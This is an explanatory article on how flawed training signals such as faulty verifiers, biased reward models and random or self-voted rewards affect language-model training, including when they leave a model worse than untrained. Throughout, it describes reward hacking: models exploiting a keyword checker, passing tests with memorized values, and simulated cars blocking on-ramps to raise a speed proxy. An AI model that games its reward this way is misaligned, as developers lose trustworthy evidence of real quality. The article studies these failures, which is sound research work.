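# When a flawed training signal does more harm than having no signal

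## Training signals, their errors and the methods that optimize them

Large language models first learn to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further to produce correct solutions, working code and replies that people find useful. Because they can rarely measure these qualities directly at scale, they rely on substitutes, such as an annotator's choice between two replies, the score of a second model fitted to such choices, or the result from a program that checks final answers. All of these substitutes are sometimes wrong. A model trained on a flawed substitute often still improves, though less than it would have with a perfect signal. Sometimes it ends up worse than it was before the further training.

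The true value V(y) of an output y is how good the output is by the standard the designers care about. The proxy reward U(y) is the score that training optimizes in place of V. The starting model $\pi_0$ is the model before it is optimized on the signal in question, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that it produces y in reply to a given question.

In most real training runs, nobody can observe V, which is why U is needed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided this problem by training models on sums of long decimal numbers. A computer can calculate such sums exactly, so they could log the average verdict of a perfect checker alongside that of the faulty checker used for training.

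### Labels, reward models and verifiers

Labels are the oldest kind of training signal. In supervised learning, a person or another model pairs each input with a label, the desired output, and training raises the probability of that output. The usual loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $\pi$ the model in training. The loss treats wrong and correct labels the same way, so training on a wrong label raises the probability of a wrong output. For an image classifier, the label is a category. For a language model, it can be a whole written reply, with the loss summed over its words. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on such replies as the step that teaches a model to answer in a question-and-answer format; early recipes used about ten thousand examples and later ones about a million.

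Many qualities have no single right output to copy. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question on which readers can disagree without either being wrong. For such cases developers collect comparisons. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick one, and the developers then fit a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

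$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{U(y_1)}}{e^{U(y_1)} + e^{U(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(U(y_1) - U(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, annotators should be equally likely to pick either. If one reply scores a point higher, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(U(y_c) - U(y_r))$ over the collected pairs, where $U$ is a reply's score, $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

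The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The formula also treats each choice as a noisy measurement of some underlying strength. If annotators consistently favor longer replies, the fitted score will rise with length, because the data don't distinguish what people like from what is good.

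A verifier is a program or model that marks an output as right or wrong, so U is usually 1 or 0. Lambert gives two examples. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box, and a script extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the second, a model is asked to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and three unit tests check whether inputs 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. A function that only stored those three values would also pass these tests.

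*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers into answer checkers, checkers that execute the output, and language models acting as judges. Each kind has its own typical failures. An answer checker that matches strings can reject a correct "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch already known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Some language-model judges have approved a reply consisting of a single colon.

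### Selecting outputs and changing the model

The simplest way to exploit a score is best-of-n selection. The developer draws n outputs from the starting model, scores each one, and keeps the output with the highest U. No weights change. What changes is the distribution of outputs that users see, and the standard measure of that change is KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

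The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows large when $\pi$ often produces outputs that $\pi_0$ produced rarely. For best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a known bound that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses. With natural logarithms the bound is 0.64 at n = 4, about 3.2 at n = 64 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes more than fifteen times as much sampling but raises the bound by only 2.7, so best-of-n stays fairly close to $\pi_0$ unless n is enormous. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers fine-tune the model on the winning outputs, which builds the effect of the selection into its weights.

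Reinforcement learning changes the weights directly. The model produces outputs, the signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Left to itself this process can carry a model far from anything the starting model would have written, so developers commonly subtract a KL penalty and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[U(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution has a simple form, and the derivation is short enough to give. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) fixes one question, adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

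$$U(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(U(y)/\beta\big)$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) states that this maximizer is unique. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B scores one point higher. The formula multiplies the odds of B by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the ideal trained model gives B about 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 86% at $\beta = 0.25$, and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$. The shift toward B is the same size whether B really is the better answer or is worse and got the extra point by mistake, because V does not appear in the formula. The penalty limits how far the model moves, regardless of whether the move is an improvement. The formula also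 keeps any answer to which the starting model gives zero probability at zero, whatever its score.

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n asymptotically optimizes the same objective as penalized reinforcement learning. Another popular method, direct preference optimization, rearranges the formula for that objective's optimal model to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. It then fits the model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

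Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, through many small updates on sampled outputs, and it may use a different objective. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models now drop the KL penalty because the runs are longer and developers consider verifiers harder to over-optimize than reward models. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the ideal solution concentrates on the reachable output with the highest score.

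### Group relative policy optimization

Much of the evidence on faulty verifiers comes from models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a near variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of proximal policy optimization that needs fewer computing resources. The earlier method trains a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead gets its estimate from a group of answers to the same question.

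For each question the current model samples G answers, and the verifier or reward model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a verifier accepts two of eight answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets 2.65. Training therefore reinforces a lone correct answer to a hard question especially strongly, but it does the same for a lone wrong answer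 that the verifier accepts by mistake. When all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Clipping then limits the size of the update. The algorithm tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of an answer under the model as it now stands and its probability under the model that sampled the batch. (In practice it does so for each token, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.) It maximizes

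$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an accepted answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a rejected answer stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. An answer whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still contributes in full.

Clipping restrains how far the model moves from where it was at the start of the current batch. That reference point resets with every batch, so small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty restrains how far the model moves from a reference model, usually the starting model, which is updated much less often or not at all. *DeepSeekMath* used both, with 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. However, it made only one update per batch. The model has not yet changed when that update is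 computed, so the ratio of its current to its earlier probabilities is exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. For example, a verifier might mark 100 answers, 40 of them correct, as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
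| Right answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The verifier rejects 4 of 40 right outputs, a false-negative rate of 10%, and accepts 12 of 60 wrong outputs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Youden's J is the share of right outputs it accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts, here 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. This equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

J is more informative than plain accuracy. The verifier in the table gives the correct verdict on 84 of 100 answers. One that rejected everything would still be correct on 60, although its verdicts would carry no information. Its J would be zero, as would that of a verifier that accepted everything. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one no better than chance, and below 0 for one that accepts wrong outputs more readily than right ones (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). *Rate or Fate?*, the paper that describes this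 scale, derives from J the direction in which training moves a model.

Real verifiers vary widely in J. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on 500 competition maths problems in which a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. A language-model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. These rates give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model verifier.

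### Random and structured error

Neither J nor the rates it is computed from show which outputs are misjudged. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments plant trigger words in a verifier, distinguish random errors from structured ones, which they call "systematic". An error is random if, given the true value of an output, it does not depend on the question or on anything else about the output. It is structured if it does, so that it recurs on the same kinds of question or output. The same definitions apply to reward models, where the error is the gap between U and V. The gap is random if it has the same distribution for all replies of equal quality, and structured if, for example, it widens with length.

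Purely random error occurs mostly in experiments, where researchers create it by flipping verdicts at a fixed rate. A trained reward model or a fixed program normally gives the same text the same score every time, even when that score is wrong.

Two checkers with the same error rates show the difference. Suppose again that there are 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and that both checkers accept all the right ones. The first checker accepts each wrong answer at random with a probability of 10%, so it accepts about six of the 60. The second accepts every answer that contains the word "clearly" and judges all others correctly. Six of the wrong answers contain the word. Each checker therefore makes about six mistakes in 100, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.90.

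Adding "clearly" to a wrong answer that lacked it raises the answer's chance of acceptance from zero to one under the keyword checker, but leaves it at one in ten under the coin-flip checker. A model can therefore learn to exploit the keyword checker by writing "clearly", but nothing it could learn to write would improve a wrong answer's chances under the coin-flip checker.

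## What counts as no signal, and what counts as harm

Suppose a model answers 50% of a test correctly. Training on a flawed signal raises its score to 62%, but the score falls to 58% as training continues. A correct signal would have raised it to 70%. The final model is 8 points better than the starting model, 12 points worse than it would have been with the correct signal, and 4 points worse than it was at its peak. Papers on flawed signals report all three differences, often under the single word "degradation".

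$V(\pi)$ is the average true value of a model's outputs. $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_U$ is the model after training on the flawed signal, and $\pi_V$ is the model that the same procedure produces from a correct signal. Net harm means $V(\pi_U) < V(\pi_0)$. A shortfall means $V(\pi_0) < V(\pi_U) < V(\pi_V)$. The remaining comparison is between the model at the end of a run and the run's best checkpoint, the saved copy with the highest true value. If true value has dropped since that checkpoint while proxy reward kept rising, the run has reached overoptimization, but the model may still be far better than $\pi_0$.

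A developer can use the shortfall to decide what better labels would be worth, and the best checkpoint to decide when to stop training. Only the comparison with the starting model helps decide whether to train at all.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the proxy reward and badly on what the designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one example. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there is any pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders:

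$$U(\pi) < U(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi) > V(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because it never gives a set of rooms a higher score than another set that is worth more.

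The definition of hackability doesn't refer to a starting model, so the same proxy is equally hackable whether training on it helps or harms. Suppose the robot begins by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and training on the attic proxy switches it to cleaning only the attic. Its true value falls from 2 to 1, which is net harm. If the robot begins by cleaning nothing, the same training raises its true value from 0 to at least 1.

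Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can predict which path an optimizer will take, and they wanted a condition under which no path is dangerous. Almost no pair of rewards passes. If policies can choose actions at random, a pair passes only when both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. A reward that is the same for every output therefore passes, since it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

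*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, called the base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes cases such as maximizing the negative of the true reward, where the result is bad but the proxy was never reasonable. Given a proxy that meets this condition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for it has lower true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result above that threshold does not count.

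*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the earlier one. Net harm keeps the second half of this definition but drops the correlation requirement, so it also covers signals that were bad from the start.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When trained to maximize the proxy, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Laidlaw and colleagues ran five such environments, and their results allow both comparisons. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last column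 adds a penalty for leaving the states and actions that the base policy usually visits.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Trained on proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 9.17 |
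| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run | 16.94 |

Every proxy did net harm when training had no penalty. With the penalty, which comes from a bound the paper proves on the loss of true reward, the same proxies produced a gain in every environment and also a shortfall in the first three. Whether a signal does net harm therefore depends on how far training optimizes it as well as on the signal itself.

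The last two rows show that clean training is a less reliable reference point than it sounds. In the tomato environment, the penalized proxy beat training on the true reward, because a run on the true reward is still one run of an imperfect algorithm. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model to stand in for true value, but did not train on it because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

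### Training on wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make what sound like claims of net harm, but most of their evidence concerns shortfall. They tried to overturn a surprising result from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, against an answer key made of its own wrong answers. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with the correct key.

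Zhu and Kang checked 20 randomly chosen "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the listed answer in a different notation. To clean the whole set, they used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, a program to compare the "wrong" answers with that list, and GPT-5 to judge the answers that didn't match. Errors by GPT-5 Pro did little harm, since a wrong answer that matched a mistaken entry was only removed from the dataset. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 judgments found no mistakes, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3%. If only 16.4% of the original answers had been right, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more of them about 1% of the time, so either the first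 sample was unlucky or a few right answers remain.

They trained the same model on the cleaned set with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500 and on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. Whether this one run counts as harm depends on what it is compared with and which metric is used.

| Compared with | Metric | Model trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers | One attempt | 8.5 to 10.0 points lower |
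| Reward for putting an answer in a box | One attempt | About equal, or lower by 1.2 to 5.6 points |
| Starting model | One attempt | Higher |
| Starting model | Several attempts | Up to 6.1 points lower |
| Its own best checkpoint, near step 200 of 600 | One attempt | Lower |

The second row compares training on wrong answers with training on a format reward, which is given for any boxed answer, right or wrong. If wrong answers do no better than the format reward, any gain probably came from learning to present answers as the test expects. Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers that had helped make the wrong key look almost as good as the right one. After this cleaning, the trained model still did better than the starting model when given one attempt.

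The rows on the starting model use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 can rise while pass@8 falls. For example, if the starting model gets each of two questions right half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training then makes the first question certain and cuts the second to one success in ten, pass@1 rises to 55% but pass@8 falls to about 78%. Something like this probably happened here. The wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give, so they were easy to reproduce, and average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, was 9% lower. The training was a small improvement for a user who takes the first answer, but a net harm for one who samples many answers and can reliably pick the right one.

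Zhu and Kang also tried an answer key of random integers between 1 and 1,000. This did net harm, leaving single-attempt accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's, even though they stopped the run early. Unlike a random reward, a random key fixes one answer per question, nearly always a wrong one, and rejects everything else, including the right answer. In most groups of 16 attempts, none matches the key, so the model learns nothing. When one attempt matches, the GRPO formula gives it an advantage of 3.87. Such a run therefore mostly reinforces wrong answers that happen to match the key, which may be why accuracy fell so far.

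In a further experiment, on translating questions into database queries, they corrected 372 of 600 training examples by hand. Models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. This is evidence that ordinary human errors in training data lower performance, but the comparison is again with clean data.

### Rewards from coin flips

"No signal" can mean not training the model at all, or training it with a reward that carries no information. A constant reward has the same effect as no training, as Shao and colleagues confirmed. But when they gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%.

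This lets us split a gain into the part a random reward would also have produced and the part the signal added. The correct answer key added 29.1 points over the starting model, but only 7.7 more than a random reward. The wrong key added 24.1, which was 2.7 more than a random reward. A format reward added 13.8, so it was better than not training but worse than a random reward. Net harm is still measured against the starting model, because a developer can always decline to train. But to credit a signal with an improvement, a developer has to show that a signal with no information would not have produced it.

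The effect depended on the model and the test. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models' scores stayed flat or fell, and smaller Qwen models tended to gain less than larger ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards, compared with 15.3 from rewards based on correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, rewards not based on correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

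The starting score also depends on the prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. By that standard, most of the coin-flip gain on MATH-500 could disappear. A baseline that is too low can also hide net harm, since training may leave a model below its best prompted score but above its score under a poor prompt.

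### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping lets a single batch raise a token's probability from 0.80 to at most 0.96, but from 0.01 only to 0.012. Random rewards push in no particular direction on average, but clipping might tilt the outcome toward behavior that is already common. This model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. During training on spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

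That shift can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy had stayed the same within each kind of answer, moving to 90% code would have raised the total by about 8 points, and moving to 100% by 11.5. Roughly half the gain must have come from something else.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping account. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker than it looks, because the unclipped part has a random sign and averages out to zero, while a small push that always goes the same way can accumulate. Their experiment is better evidence, because accuracy often still rose when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when it was on.

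Another explanation is contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by showing models the first 60% of each problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. On this view, training with random rewards makes it easier for the model to recall memorized answers.

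In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for that recall inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, layer by layer. This recovered much of the accuracy gain up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Scaling certain neurons in the layers they identified strengthened or weakened the effect. On LiveMathBench, their control for contamination, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They think this gain may come from better formatting and from abilities the model already had.

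Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, the strength of the model. If $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are right, coin-flip rewards cost the right answers, compared with correct rewards, an expected advantage of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when either fourteen or two are right, so a strong model should train more smoothly than a middling one, but so should a very weak one. The loss also measures a shortfall, and the expected push toward right answers under coin flips is zero for weak and strong models alike, so a smaller loss does not explain why accuracy should go up.

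Their experiments do extend the effect beyond Qwen. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. A smaller Qwen-Math model gained little, although it may have been just as contaminated. These results don't rule out memorization, since Chen and colleagues describe both the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

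In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using synthetic arithmetic questions. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers. The researchers stored the answers, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. Within a set, both checkpoints saw the same answers with the same rewards.

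| Answers written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The learners had the same number of wrong answers that happened to get a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. Something about the later checkpoint itself made it respond more. Mao and colleagues call this reachability, the performance a model can reach through further training under given limits.

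A single run can dominate these averages. In the second row, one of the 16 runs reached 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. It accounts for nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5 points; the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking out the lucky run would have required a set of correct answers, and using them to pick it would itself have supplied a signal. The same is true of picking the best checkpoint of a single run.

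Mao and colleagues also prove that independent coin flips carry no information about correctness. Changing the definition of a right answer would not change the distribution of training runs. Any improvement must therefore come from the model's existing abilities and the prompts. They tested the role of the prompts by replacing the questions with random tokens. The best run of one checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run rose above 23% without it.

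Contamination probably inflates the Qwen results on MATH-500, but it cannot explain the gains on newly generated arithmetic. Random rewards are an empty signal, yet training on them makes some starting models worse overall. Across twelve OLMo-2 checkpoints from the later phase of training, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

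### Rewards a model generates for itself

A signal can also come from the model's own answers. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards agreement with it. This differs from a coin-flip reward, even though it adds no outside information about the right answer, because the reward depends on the model's answer and often tracks correctness. When Shao and colleagues used labels from the starting model's 64 answers to each question, MATH-500 accuracy rose by 27.1 points, close to the result with correct labels.

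The reward can be much more accurate than the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were. When a model's wrong answers vary, a wrong label matches only a few of them, and the reward correctly marks the rest as wrong.

The remaining errors are systematic. They occur on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, and training on those questions makes the model more confident in its mistake. How much this matters seems to depend on scale. Voting can help a great deal on small sets, or when the model trains on the test questions themselves without their answers. In one study, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, with training sets of the usual size, every self-generated reward eventually collapsed, even the most stable ones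 by roughly 1,000 steps. In one voting run, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

Some outside information can prevent collapse, depending on where it is used. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random.

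Average accuracy can hide losses even without a collapse. In a study of three models that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with voting left pass@1 flat or higher, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve 0.7%.

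## Why extra information can hurt an optimizer but not an ideal decision-maker

Training a model on an answer key of random integers lowered its accuracy by up to 27.8 points, even though such a key contains almost no information about mathematics. A person given the same key could throw it away. According to a theorem in decision theory, information that one is free to ignore should never do harm.

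### Good's theorem and Blackwell's ordering

The statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem in 1967, in a three-page note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good's agent must choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. She has a probability for each hypothesis and a utility $u_{ij}$ for each act $j$ under each hypothesis, and she picks the act with the highest expected utility. Before choosing, she may make a free observation with possible results $E_k$. Write

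$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

for what act $j$ contributes to her expected utility in the cases where she observes $E_k$. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is her expected utility if she looks first and picks the best act for each result. The right side is her expected utility if she picks one act without looking. Someone who looks can still pick the same act every time, so the left side can't be smaller. The two are equal when one act is best whatever she observes.

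Suppose exactly one of two answers, A and B, is right, and A has a 60% chance of being right. The agent scores a point for picking the right answer. The agent can consult a checker that names the right answer with the same probability whether that answer is A or B.

| How often the checker is right | Best use of its verdict | Score with best use | Score if she always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
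| No checker | Pick A | 60% | n/a |
| 70% | Follow it | 70% | 70% |
| 55% | Ignore it and pick A | 60% | 55% |
| 20% | Pick the other answer | 80% | 20% |

The 55% checker doesn't help her, because its verdict never changes which option is better. A verdict for A raises the probability of A to about 65%, and a verdict for B lowers it to about 55%, so A is still more likely either way. With the 70% checker, those probabilities are 78% and 39%, so a verdict for B changes her choice. The third column never drops below 60%, but the last column does, even for a checker that is better than chance.

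In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if someone could imitate the second by adding randomness to the first one's results. He also proved the converse for two hypotheses, and settled the general case two years later. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test: the more informative source spreads the agent's probabilities further apart, as the 70% checker did.

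Randomly reversing 37.5% of the verdicts from a checker that is right 70% of the time makes it right 55% of the time. Randomly reversing five in six verdicts from a checker that is right 20% of the time makes it right 70% of the time, so the 20% checker is more informative than the 70% checker. A coin flip is the least informative signal, because anyone can imitate it using any other signal, and an agent with a coin does exactly as well as an agent with no signal.

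The ordering leaves many pairs unranked. One verifier might accept no wrong answers but reject 30% of right ones, while another rejects no right answers but accepts 30% of wrong ones. Neither verifier's output can be reproduced from the other's, and which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How training breaks the theorem's premises

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz says that Good's conclusion is false in general and examines what its proof assumes. Three of these assumptions matter for training: the agent knows how the signal is produced, including how often it is wrong; she can ignore it; and she chooses by the goal she really cares about.

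Without accurate knowledge of the signal, the guarantee covers only what the agent expects to gain. Hosiasson showed that better-informed bettors win at least as much if their probabilities match the actual frequencies. Without that assumption, she showed only that they expect to win at least as much. For example, someone who trusts the 20% checker expects to gain from it but loses 40 points.

Ordinary training treats each reward as correct, even when the checker supplying it is usually wrong. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, and the checker picks the right answer only 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for the answer the checker picks and 0 for the other, so the right answer earns 0.2 on average and the wrong answer 0.8. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{(0.2-0.8)/0.5}$,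 or 0.30, and the model's accuracy falls to 31%. A developer who knew that the checker was usually wrong could swap the rewards, and the same formula would give 83% from the same verdicts. Some training rules try to correct for an estimated bias in the signal.

The model can't discard a bad verdict either. The KL penalty and GRPO's skipping of groups with equal rewards work the same way whether or not the rewards are reliable. The developer, however, can compare the trained model with the starting model on a test they trust and keep the better one. The most they can then lose is the effort spent on the training run, plus any harm from errors in the test. Without such a test, they are committed in advance to whatever the signal produces, like the agent in the table's last column.

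Good's agent also gets no reward for agreeing with the checker. She uses its verdict as evidence about which answer is right, whereas training optimizes a model to get a favorable verdict. Knowing more about the signal would not fix this, because a model that could predict the keyword checker perfectly would put "clearly" in every answer.

Maximizing the verdict can also change how reliable it is. Good's proof assumes that the chance of each observation under each hypothesis doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Training changes the model's outputs, which can change the verifier's error rates. For example, a verifier that accepts 10% of the model's wrong answers before training may accept nearly all of its wrong answers afterward.

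### When no incentive is the best incentive

Economists have long studied agents who respond to a measure of someone else's goal. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collects cases from politics, medicine, orphanages and elsewhere. Kerr blamed a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and a habit of rewarding the parts of a job that are easy to see.

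Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the later example of Sears, which paid mechanics in its car-repair shops based on the profit from repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the shops statewide, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992. This evidence is anecdotal, and Gibbons also mentions a well-documented case in which output rose after a firm that installs car windshields switched from salaries to piece rates. But he adds that not all jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor.

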